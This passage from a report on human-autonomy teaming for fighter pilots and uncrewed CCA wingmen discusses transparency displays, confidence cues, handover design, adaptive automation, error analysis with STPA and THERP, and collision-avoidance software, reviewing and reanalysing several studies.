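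Experiments suggest that labels affect attitudes more consistently than performance. In Shaw's experiment, the word "teammate" raised trust but not scores. Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 crews that their human pilot was software. Team scores were almost the same, but people who had been told this liked the pilot more. They also made more suggestions to their teammates (696 against 511), which the researchers interpret as a need for control, although the average difference was not statistically significant. Of those told the pilot was software, 90% later said they had suspected that the pilot was human, so the label may have had less effect than it would with real software.

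In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, people who thought a teammate was artificial performed worse overall but better on the hardest task. This result can't settle the dispute either, because believing that a partner is artificial is different from choosing between "teammate" and "tool".

Pritchett combines the two sides. She wants software to behave like a good team member by announcing what it is doing, explaining its strategy and asking for help when it nears its limits, while the law still holds the pilot responsible. Designers can turn this into requirements without settling on a term. If the CCA's confidence in the two vehicles is 55% and 45%, the software should ask the pilot to choose, because people are poor at watching for rare problems and may not notice the uncertainty themselves. The order should also state what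 the CCA may do if the pilot doesn't answer, so that the pilot, who is responsible for the result, has agreed to it in advance.

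## Designing displays and changes of control

When a CCA's software prompts the pilot to choose between two vehicles, the pilot has to notice the request, understand why the software's confidence is low, and know what will happen if they don't answer. Designers must decide how much of the software's state, reasons and confidence to show, when to call for the pilot's attention, and whether the pilot or the software starts a handover. These choices all draw on the pilot's limited attention, because reading explanations and answering requests for permission take time.

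### What to show of the software's reasoning

A common guide is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It takes the three steps of situation awareness and applies them to the software. For the fuel message, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the display shows | Example on the tablet |
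|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the software is doing and intends to do | Replace CCA 2 with CCA 4 |
| 2 | Why | CCA 2 needs 26 minutes of fuel and has 20 |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | Three-minute gap on the left; 90% confident in the fuel estimate |

The argument for showing all three lines is that a pilot who sees only the first must either accept the swap on faith or work out the rest. The second line lets the pilot catch a faulty estimate, and the third helps them plan around the gap. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) recommend clearly explaining the software's decisions, particularly at handovers, when the pilot needs to know why the software is taking or giving up control.

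A picture can help explain a software agent's decisions. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers assessed agents that issued instructions to aircraft, using a display that marked which aircraft an agent treated as relevant. The controllers checked whether the agent had picked the right aircraft, then whether its plan suited those aircraft. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and adjusted their trust accordingly. Transparency was useful partly because it exposed weak reasoning. A CCA's tablet could similarly highlight the threats and aircraft that the software took into account, which a pilot can check faster than a paragraph of reasons. The controllers found one agent easier to interpret than another, so the same picture may not suit all software.

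The argument against showing more detail is that every extra line draws the pilot's attention from the rest of the cockpit. The pilots who first tried the CCA interface wanted all the information, but later asked to see less. A reasonable compromise for the fuel message would be to show the action and its main consequence immediately, and the fuel figures when the pilot taps the message.

### Displays of changing confidence

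An overall success rate doesn't show whether software is right at a given moment, so in 2006 McGuirl and Sarter introduced a display of a system's current confidence and how it had changed over time. The system advised pilots on dealing with ice on the aircraft. In a simulator, instructor pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer icing-related stalls than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability, and more often reversed a response that wasn't working. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) cites the display as a basis for work on software that flies dogfights.

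Taylor's team put three cues in a virtual-reality version of a pilot's helmet display. The first showed whether the software judged the aircraft to be on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way this was changing. The second showed the estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. The third warned of the direction and force of the next manoeuvre, with a voice alert before a violent one. In early trials, pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate, and Taylor concluded that it would have to be reliable to be useful. The manoeuvre warning wasn't fully working when pilots assessed the display.

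The software also reassessed the fight several times a second, too fast for pilots to follow, so Taylor recommends slowing down the display. The simplest way is to show an average, but this can hide a sudden drop. If confidence in a target falls from 90% to 50%, a five-second average will still show 82% one second later. It would be safer to smooth small changes but immediately show any drop that crosses the threshold for accepting the advice.

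Confidence figures can do harm if they are wrong. Scielzo and Lin report that in the CAE study, where the tablet showed a confidence figure for each radar signal, people identified targets significantly less accurately in missions where the figures were mostly misleading. Before showing "90%" to a pilot, designers should check that the software is right in about 90% of the cases where it gives that figure.

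Designers can also show a cue only when the pilot's trust seems to be wrong. Taylor describes a rule from Okamura and Yamada (2020) that compares three probabilities: the software's real chance of success, the pilot's chance of success without it, and the pilot's estimate of the software's chance. The pilot trusts the software too much if

pilot's estimate > pilot's own chance > software's real chance

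and too little if both signs are reversed. Suppose a pilot can identify 75% of targets unaided and believes that the software identifies 90%. If it identifies only 65% among decoys, the rule calls for a warning. In clear conditions, where it identifies 95%, the pilot's estimate is slightly low, but no cue appears because the pilot would correctly use the software anyway. Okamura and Yamada tested four types of cue, and each improved calibration compared with no cue. The rule saves attention, but it requires a reliable estimate of the pilot's trust.

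### An Army experiment on transparency and handovers

Experiments can help show whether transparency is worth the attention it takes. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested transparency together with the choice of who starts a handover. Twenty-four Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours did four tasks at once (warning lights, radio calls, tracking and fuel) on a desktop simulator, much as in the earlier Army study. Software could take over any of the tasks, and in every condition it scored about 80% of the maximum, or 85% for tracking.

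Each aviator flew four ten-minute blocks, one for every combination of two displays and two kinds of handover:

- With the opaque display, the aviator saw only a switch for each task, which showed whether the software was doing it.
- The transparent display added a panel with the aviator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. The aviator could also use it to adjust how the software made its decisions.
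- In a voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest giving a task to the software or taking it back, and the aviator decided.
- In a forced handover, the software moved the task by itself, and the aviator could neither refuse nor start a change.

Vogl and colleagues combined their measures into overall scores for workload, situation awareness and trust. They give effect sizes as η², which is roughly the share of the variation in a score that a design choice explains once other known differences are set aside. The display significantly affected workload (η² = 0.35) and awareness (0.29), but not trust (0.11, p = 0.098). The type of handover significantly affected awareness (0.58) and trust (0.34), but not workload (0.07). The combination of display and handover also affected workload (0.29) and awareness (0.24).

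They conclude that the transparent display raised workload and reduced awareness, while voluntary handovers improved understanding and trust. They recommend using opaque displays with voluntary handovers by default, and transparent displays only in training, in quieter phases of flight or when the pilot asks for them.

A combined score can show that two displays differ without showing which is better, so the direction has to come from the individual measures. These are the averages from the study's own table, with scores that Vogl and colleagues had reversed turned the right way round:

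| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score (%) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score (%) | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| NASA-TLX workload rating (of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Perception (of 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding (of 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
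| Anticipation (of 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

The figures contradict the main conclusion about displays, that transparency raised workload. Only two of the ten workload measures differed significantly between the displays, multitasking efficiency (partial η² = 0.92) and the warning-light score (0.46), and aviators did better on both with the transparent display. The two workload ratings did not differ significantly. Vogl and colleagues had reversed the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload, but they seem to have later read higher numbers as better performance. Unless the table's columns are mislabelled, the experiment gives no good evidence that transparency raised workload.

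The results for awareness are mixed. Understanding was a little better with the opaque display, averaging 0.78 against 0.70 for the transparent one. Anticipation was much better with the transparent display, at 0.63 against 0.29, although the study's text states the opposite. However, one of the anticipation questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which has little to do with flying.

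The evidence for voluntary handovers is stronger. Average understanding was 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones, and radio scores were 69% and 44%. Part of the gain in understanding may be due to memory, because one question asked which tasks had recently been automated, and aviators who moved the switches themselves would remember this more easily. Perception was slightly worse with voluntary handovers (0.56 against 0.64), perhaps because the aviators had to spend time on the suggestions.

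The evidence on trust is weaker than the combined score suggests. Only one of the seven individual measures differed significantly with the type of handover. Aviators looked less at the fuel task while the software was doing it if they had chosen to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but an aviator who has just lost a task without warning may look at it to find out what happened. Trust ratings hardly changed. The software's reliability was constant, so the experiment couldn't test whether trust changed with reliability.

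### Should opaque displays be the default?

The four-task simulation is a fair test of whether an extra panel distracts people from other work, since they have to divide their eyes and hands between tasks much as they do in a cockpit. But it doesn't test the main purpose of transparency well, because the panel gave aviators little help in catching the software's mistakes. It explained why the software classed the aviator as busy, but not why a fuel estimate might be wrong or why one target looked more like a decoy than another. The mistakes also had little consequence, and the software did the aviators' tasks only about 6% to 15% of the time.

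An opaque display would therefore be a risky default for a CCA that recommends which target to attack. The 2024 review by Vogl and colleagues and the air traffic study both support showing the reasons for a decision, and nothing in the Army table outweighs their evidence. The advice to let pilots call up details on demand still makes sense for information that nobody needs during an attack, such as the thresholds of the workload estimate.

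A follow-up could use the same four tasks with software that sometimes fails, and test each part of the transparent panel separately. One group would see only the software's reasons, another only its confidence and a third only the workload estimate. Counting how many wrong actions each group accepted would show which of these is worth displaying.

### Calling for the pilot's attention

Information on a screen is useful only if the pilot looks at it in time. A pilot whose aircraft is flying itself has to divide attention between the software and other tasks, and may watch the software too much or too little.

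Smith and Schnell tested an aid for this problem in flight, partly funded by DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Pilots did non-flying tasks related to the fight while their aircraft went through live combat manoeuvres, with and without a system meant to correct how they divided their attention. With the system, pilots performed better overall, reported more trust and had a lower workload. This is encouraging because a cockpit aid can easily become another thing to monitor.

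The manoeuvres in these flights were real, but the autonomy was simulated and no software was in control. The result is therefore good evidence about how pilots divide their attention under the physical forces of a dogfight. It is weaker evidence about trust, because higher trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. A later test could introduce occasional software errors and check whether pilots with the aid catch more of them than pilots without it.

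*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the display reacted to where people were looking. Twenty-five students, most with military training, acted as mission commanders. Each used four large screens and worked with three simulated drone operators to protect a convoy. When an important change occurred, such as the loss of a drone, the display showed a cue only if the commander didn't look at the relevant area within three seconds. The cue was a message, a change of colour or a blinking box.

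Scores, based mainly on how well the convoy survived and how long the mission took, were significantly higher with the aid (p = 0.013). But the gain appeared only among people who did their first mission without the aid. Those who started with the aid did about equally well in both missions.

Practice could produce this pattern even if the aid helps everyone. Suppose the aid and one practice mission each raise scores by five points. People who get the aid second would improve by ten points, and people who get it first would score the same both times, because practice makes up for losing the aid. Alternatively, it may be that only people who already know the task can use the cues. Jei and colleagues recommend giving the aid to one group and not to another, which would settle the question.

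The aid didn't make people significantly faster at their first decision after an interruption. Jei and colleagues report that 88% of participants didn't notice the cues, and suggest the cues may have worked unconsciously. It seems at least as likely that people saw the messages without realising their own gaze had triggered them, since several said in interviews that they had acted on messages about lost drones.

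For the F-22 pilot, a fixed three-second limit would cause needless alerts. The software can wait if the fuel decision isn't due for a minute, and a blinking box may be dangerous while the pilot is evading a missile. It would be better to time the alert by counting back from the deadline, allowing for how long the pilot takes to notice and decide. The software also shouldn't treat a glance as proof that the pilot has understood.

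### Who starts a handover

Researchers distinguish between adaptable automation, which the pilot adjusts, and adaptive automation, which adjusts itself to the pilot's state or the situation. In practice there are several steps between them:

| Who starts the change | What happens with the fuel problem | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot | The pilot tells the software to manage fuel and swap CCAs as needed | A busy pilot may not think of it |
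| The software suggests, and the pilot agrees | A message recommends the swap and waits | The decision arrives at a busy moment |
| The software acts unless the pilot objects | The swap begins after ten seconds unless the pilot cancels it | The pilot may miss the countdown |
| The software | The CCAs swap, and the tablet reports it | The pilot may plan around the old formation |

*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites evidence that people are often overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. This weakens the case for leaving the decision to the pilot, who may not notice when they are close to overload.

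A natural middle course is for the software to suggest a change of control. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tested this in a simulated Rafale, a French fighter, on a mission with ground strikes, refuelling and enemy missiles. Participants flew without assistance, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with software that recommended that it take over the aircraft's altitude and heading. They could accept or reject the recommendation.

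| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | Software recommends a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| NASA-TLX workload (of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The trend favours recommendations, but practice could explain part of it. The protocol lists the six flights in the order no assistance, autopilot, recommendations, then the same again, with essentially the same mission each time. If participants flew them in that order, they had the most practice in each round when they reached the recommendations. Paul and colleagues present the figures as initial benchmarks, so the figures are best treated as a reason to run a larger test that varies the order.

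More capable software can also leave people less aware of the situation. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* compared two automated pilots on reconnaissance missions. According to the study's 2024 presentation, 70.3% of participants answered a question about the situation correctly when the automated pilot followed waypoints, but only 44.4% did when it also avoided collisions, although the aircraft suffered less damage. The study recommends software that encourages people to stay engaged. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) similarly suggests that controllers could keep their skills by regularly doing the work by hand. It also argues that displays should help people calibrate their trust as they work, so that people don't have to do all the adapting themselves.

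### Software that senses workload and takes over tasks

Adaptive automation that responds to the pilot runs in a loop:

1. Sensing. The software collects signs of the pilot's state, such as gaze and heart rate, along with the tasks in progress and the phase of flight.
2. Estimation. A model turns these into an estimate of workload.
3. Adaptation. If the estimate is too high, the software takes over a task or suggests doing so. If it is too low, the software gives a task back to keep the pilot engaged.

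The change affects the pilot's workload, so the loop starts again. In the Army experiment, Vogl and colleagues avoided the hardest part, measuring workload with body sensors, by using an IMPRINT model of all 192 combinations of tasks instead. The software could forecast workload five seconds ahead because it had the scenario in advance. In a real battle, it would have to work with noisy sensors and without the enemy's plans.

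A task can bounce back and forth between the pilot and the software even when the workload estimate is perfect. Suppose the software takes over fuel management when workload passes 60, Andrews's overload threshold, and hands it back when workload drops below 60. The pilot's other tasks add up to 52, and fuel management adds 11.2, for a total of 63.2. The software takes over, workload falls to 52, and the software hands the task back. Workload then returns to 63.2, and the cycle repeats. *SAHRTA* (2020), which describes a system for adapting robots to their operators, warns that this "yo-yo effect" may itself increase workload, and says that how often to switch is still an open question.

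Separate thresholds for taking and returning the task help to prevent this. If the software takes the task when workload rises above 60 but returns it only when workload falls below 45, it keeps the task while the pilot's other work stays at 52. When that work drops to 44, the software returns the task and the pilot's total workload becomes 55.2, below the threshold of 60.

But the handover also takes effort. Rowan found that the leftover load lasted up to 30 seconds and modelled it as an extra task with a rating of 7.6. Adding it to the example gives 62.8, so software that detects the extra load would immediately take the task away again. The designer could lower the return threshold to about 41 (60 − 11.2 − 7.6), or have the software make no further changes for 30 seconds.

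Rowan's ratings also give an estimate of how long a takeover must last to be worthwhile. Tracking by hand scored 11.3 and watching the automation do it scored 1.67, a reduction of about 9.6. Handing the task to the software and taking it back each added 7.6 for 30 seconds. The software would therefore need to keep the task for about 47 seconds (2 × 7.6 × 30 / 9.63) before it reduced total workload. This is a rough figure from a desktop simulation, but it suggests that handing over a task for a single hard turn could increase the pilot's workload overall.

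If the software acts only after workload has stayed high for five seconds, it won't react to a single radio call, but half of a ten-second peak will be over before it helps. A handover brings little relief in its first 30 seconds, so software that waits for overload may make it worse. For predictable peaks, it would be better to offer the handover on the way to the fight, when the pilot has time to understand it.

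Pilots may also fail to notice a change of control. In the last of Rowan's three studies, 15 of the 40 participants didn't immediately notice that the software had started tracking, despite six cues and extra training. In the previous study, six people misread who was in control and got no relief from the automation. Rowan advises against simply switching a task on or off, and recommends making the cues more conspicuous and giving people time to adjust.

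Pilots manage their own workload as well, which can mislead the software. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes research in which air traffic controllers switched to less demanding strategies when their workload became too high. An overloaded F-22 pilot might likewise stop checking the rear CCAs. The sensors would then show a lower workload, and the software could treat this as spare capacity and hand over another task. The software should therefore check which tasks the pilot is neglecting before it hands any back.

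Requiring the pilot's consent stops most of the bouncing between pilot and software, because a pilot who has just taken a task back can refuse to give it up again. It also makes the change of control harder to miss. In the earlier Army study, aviators tended to accept prompts when their workload was higher, so requiring consent doesn't necessarily keep help from those who need it. But a pilot who is fully occupied with a missile may not answer. For that case, pilots could agree before the flight which easily reversed tasks the software may take, such as holding formation. The software would still need an answer before attacking a target.

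Some changes of control don't need a handover. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety limit that adjusts the aircraft's behaviour more or less aggressively depending on the operator's measured attention. If a CCA approaches another aircraft, a pilot who is watching might see only a slight correction, while one who is looking elsewhere would get an earlier and firmer one. This gradual adjustment avoids an abrupt change of control, but the pilot still needs to see that the software is intervening, because the CCA's path will not match the order the pilot gave.

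## Finding the errors pilot and software can make together

Safety software turns a CCA away from another aircraft, and the pilot, who can't see why, repeats the original order. The software turns the CCA away again. The CCA never gets where the pilot needs it, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Designers can find many problems of this kind before the first flight by taking each order a pilot can give and working out how it could go wrong.

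### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The usual vocabulary for people's errors comes from the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished four kinds of unsafe act:

| Type | What happens | Example with CCAs | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The person intends the right action but does another | The pilot means to select CCA 2 and taps CCA 3 | Larger, more separate buttons |
| Lapse | The person forgets a step | The pilot puts off the fuel message during a turn and never returns to it | A reminder timed to the deadline |
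| Mistake | The person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong | The pilot keeps a CCA in position, believing it has enough fuel | Better information or training |
| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | The pilot approves targets without opening the images, to save time | A quicker check, or a more realistic rule |

In October 2025, a student pilot in an OA-1K Skyraider II, a propeller-driven Air Force attack aircraft, shut off the fuel supply and had to crash-land. Air Force investigators found that the student had reached for the wrong fuel control (Scanlon, 2026, *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash*). This sounds like a slip, which designers could make less likely by moving the controls apart or giving them different shapes. But if the student believed it was the right control, it was a mistake, and training might help more. Investigators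 usually have to ask the pilot, because flight data can show the movement but not the intention behind it.

### Errors that neither side makes alone

Mode confusion occurs when the pilot acts as if the software were in a different mode. For example, a CCA might avoid known missile sites while carrying out a play, but fly straight to any point the pilot taps on the map. A pilot who taps a point beyond a missile site, expecting the CCA to go around, would send it over the site.

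The pilot and the software can also each leave the same job to the other. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to hazard analysis, warns of diffusion of responsibility when two controllers share a process. The F-22 pilot may stop scanning the left flank because a CCA is there, while the CCA's software leaves faint radar contacts for the pilot to sort out. Neither then deals with a faint contact on the left. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* describes similar problems in Norwegian military multi-drone missions, including unclear roles and mismatched intent between operators and software.

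A pilot can take over too late even when responding exactly as trained. If a CCA needs eight seconds to turn clear of a collision and the pilot needs six to notice a warning and decide what to do, a warning given ten seconds before the collision comes four seconds too late.

Wrong data that both the pilot and the software accept is probably the hardest of these errors to notice. Suppose the data link delivers an old position for a friendly aircraft. The software finds no friendly aircraft near a radar contact and labels the contact hostile. The pilot checks the label against the map, which uses the same old position, and agrees. The check makes the pilot more confident without adding any information. To catch the error, the pilot would need a separate source, such as a radio call to the other aircraft.

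### Why an inquiry shouldn't stop at "human error"

In each of these cases, it is more useful for an investigator to ask why the pilot's action seemed right at the time, and what the designers had expected the pilot to do instead, than to blame the pilot for not checking or for reacting too slowly. Blaming the pilot would give designers nothing to change, so the next pilot would have the same display and data.

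The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took this approach after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The crews could have used a set procedure to override MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft into dives. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined what Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had assumed pilots would do. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

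Boeing's hazard assessments relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS activation. The NTSB said in a statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation that the accident pilots' responses did not match these assumptions. The crews faced several alarms and alerts at once, which did not prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Aerospace America reports that Boeing had not originally tested how pilots would respond to all the alerts that could accompany the fault. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) adds that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

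One of the NTSB's seven recommendations was that safety assessments consider how every possible combination of alerts affects pilots' responses. A CCA designer might similarly assume that a pilot will cancel a wrong attack within five seconds. The designer should write that assumption down and test it with ordinary squadron pilots while a missile warning sounds, the radio is busy and the other three CCAs are sending messages. If pilots take 12 seconds, the design has to change, because telling them to be quicker would still rely on the five-second assumption.

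### A crash that wasn't a team error

Some accidents, such as the YFQ-42A crash in April 2026, have little to do with how well people and software work together. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The fault was in a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

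Nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone gave a bad order or missed a chance to step in. A clearer tablet or better-calibrated trust would not have corrected the autopilot's figures. Before treating an accident as a team error, investigators should ask whether the person could have prevented it with the information and time available. If not, the software and its testing need fixing. Adding a pilot to watch for the fault could make matters worse by creating a safeguard that doesn't work in practice.

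### Three methods for analysing error

Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) from Reason's work to classify the causes of accidents in US naval aviation. Its four levels are the unsafe act, the conditions behind it, supervision, and the organisation. For the Skyraider crash, an analyst would classify the student's action and then look for causes at the other levels, such as similar controls or hurried training. A service can use patterns across many accidents to decide where to spend money. But CCAs have had few accidents to classify, and a programmer can't work out what to change from a category such as "decision error".

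Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error. SPAR-H, a method from the US nuclear industry, starts with a 1 in 100 chance that a person will misdiagnose a problem. The analyst multiplies this by 10 if there is barely enough time and by 2 if stress is high, so the chance is 1 in 5 when both apply. These figures help designers compare risks, but a rate from a power station may not apply to a cockpit.

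System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. The analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation, then for reasons a person or program might give them. Often the pilot believes something false, such as that a CCA has enough fuel, or the autopilot has a wrong value for the aircraft's weight. Robertson (2019) applied STPA to an Air Force concept for an uncrewed wingman, and argues that earlier analyses of such aircraft concentrated on the probability that a component would fail, which overlooks accidents where every component works as designed.

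| Method | Starting point | Result | Main weakness for CCAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFACS | Past accidents | Patterns of causes | Few accidents to learn from |
| Human reliability analysis | A task and its conditions | A probability of error | Rates may come from very different work |
| STPA | Losses to prevent and commands people can give | Unsafe commands, their causes and design requirements | Gives no probabilities, and can produce a very long list |

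### STPA for one order to a CCA

*Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) uses STPA to study an operator who approves or rejects plans that software makes for several drones. The F-22 pilot has a similar role when approving a swap of CCAs. Suppose CCA 2 must turn for home in six minutes, and CCA 4 needs four minutes to replace it. The pilot then has two minutes to approve the swap before a gap becomes unavoidable.

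The analysis begins with the losses to prevent, such as a death, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission. The analyst then lists hazards, which are states that could lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that no CCA covers the left flank. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. In it, the pilot sends an approval to the mission software, which sends a route to the flight software, and information about fuel and position comes back up.

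Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| How the command is unsafe | Example for "approve the swap" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The pilot ignores a good recommendation, and the flank is left open |
| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | The pilot approves a replacement with a faulty radar |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pilot approves after CCA 4 can no longer arrive in time |
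| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Doesn't apply, because an approval is a single tap |

The analyst asks why a competent pilot might approve too late. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues describe a case in which a request isn't urgent when it arrives but becomes urgent as the situation changes, and the system doesn't alert the operator. In the CCA example, a new threat appears after 40 seconds and forces CCA 4 onto a route that takes five minutes. The deadline for a useful approval drops from two minutes to one, but the message looks the same. The pilot approves after 90 seconds, believing there is still time, and CCA 4 arrives 30 seconds late.

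The false belief leads directly to a requirement that a programmer can implement:

*While a swap awaits approval, the software shall recalculate the latest useful approval time at least once a second and show the time remaining. It shall alert the pilot when 20 seconds or less remain, and withdraw the recommendation when no time remains.*

A tester can check this by moving the threat in a simulator. The alert should appear at 40 seconds and the recommendation should lapse at 60.

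The analyst then has to examine the new requirement in the same way, because a fix can introduce new hazards. If the message disappears just as the pilot reaches for it, the pilot may tap whatever takes its place, a slip caused by the safety feature. The expired message should therefore stay in place, greyed out, for a few seconds. Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues also warn of software that revises its plan so often that the operator never finishes assessing one. The software could update the countdown every second but change its choice of CCA only when the old choice no longer works.

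This example covers one cause of one unsafe command. The full drone study found 130 causal scenarios and produced 65 design recommendations and 64 open questions. Designers can rank the scenarios by the losses involved, but STPA doesn't show which are most likely.

Combinations of commands can also be unsafe, even when each command is reasonable alone. For example, the F-22 pilot might approve the swap just as a wingman orders CCA 4 to investigate a radar, and together the two orders would leave one job undone. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* extends STPA to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the extended method found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

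### How good is the evidence for STPA?

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a trial in which experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation authorities learned STPA and applied it to real systems. They then compared their results with problems that had emerged in service, which they had not known about beforehand. The experts found real flaws, including in how people interacted with the systems, that separate teams using standard methods had overlooked. Most also thought that STPA would catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice.

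The opinion about the 737 MAX is weak evidence because everyone already knew how the aircraft had crashed. The comparison using unknown problems was a fairer test, but the report's numerical results are survey answers, so they don't show what share of the flaws each method found or how many false leads it produced. Thomas is also a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. A stronger test would give matched teams the same CCA design with known flaws, have each team use a different method, and count what they found per hour of work.

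Thomas and Van Houdt also say that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator. That is a real cost for a small software company, but probably modest compared with redesigning an interface after the flight tests.

### Why error rates can't simply be multiplied

One of the experts in that trial objected to putting numbers on human performance at all, because a single number ignores the context. Designers still need some estimate of how often a wrong target will get past both the software and the pilot, and the usual mistake is to treat their errors as independent.

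Suppose the software picks a wrong target once in 100 cases, and pilots in a trial catch 90% of these errors. Multiplying 1/100 by 1/10 gives 1 in 1,000. But if pilots in service monitor less closely because the software is usually right, they may catch only 50%. A wrong target then gets through once in 200 cases, five times as often as the first calculation suggested. The correct formula is

P(wrong target gets through) = P(software is wrong) × P(pilot misses it, given that the software is wrong)

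The last term must come from conditions like those in service, including the long runs of correct advice that affect over-reliance.

A software improvement can make the pilot and software less safe as a pair. If the old version was wrong in one case in 50 and pilots caught 90% of its errors, a wrong target got through in one case in 500. If an update halves the software's error rate to one in 100, but pilots relax and catch only half of the errors, a wrong target gets through in one case in 200. Pilots would have to catch at least 80% of the new version's errors for the pair to be no less safe than before.

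Shared data makes the pilot's and software's errors dependent even if the pilot never relaxes. Suppose one in five of the software's errors comes from bad data that the pilot also sees and can't check. The pilot misses all of these and 10% of the rest, or 28% altogether. The rate of missed errors is then about 1 in 360.

Some human reliability methods include an adjustment for dependence. THERP, a method developed for nuclear power stations, has formulas for how much one failure raises the chance of another. Applied to a pilot who would normally miss 10% of errors, they give:

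| Dependence | Chance that the pilot misses the error | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1 in 690 |
| Moderate | 23% | 1 in 440 |
| High | 55% | 1 in 180 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The analyst chooses the level by judgement, and the choice changes the answer by up to a factor of ten. THERP was also designed for people, not for a pilot and a program. The table is therefore better for showing how much the answer depends on the assumption than for predicting a CCA's accident rate.

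### Software that guards against pilot error

Software can also safeguard the pilot. The Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls up and hands control back. It is for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high g-forces. A warning alone isn't enough, because an unconscious pilot can't respond and a disoriented one may make the wrong manoeuvre.

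*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and if it keeps interrupting them, it may be off when they need it.

To limit needless interventions, the developers measured how long pilots would wait before pulling up. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. From these flights, the developers worked out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would clear the ground.

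If the budget is 1.5 seconds and errors in the terrain map or the aircraft's position could use up half a second, the system has to start its recovery within the first second. Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but a measure based on time accounts for the fact that 500 feet may be plenty in level flight and far too little in a dive.

The recovery is a wings-level, 5-g pull-up, which matches how pilots train. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's head-up display move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point of intervention, so a conscious pilot can anticipate the recovery.

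Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned its reliability in tests, the marks on the display and the familiar manoeuvre. The study doesn't measure how much each feature contributed to their trust or report how often the system intervened needlessly. Test pilots with long experience of the system may also trust it for reasons that a new squadron pilot wouldn't share.

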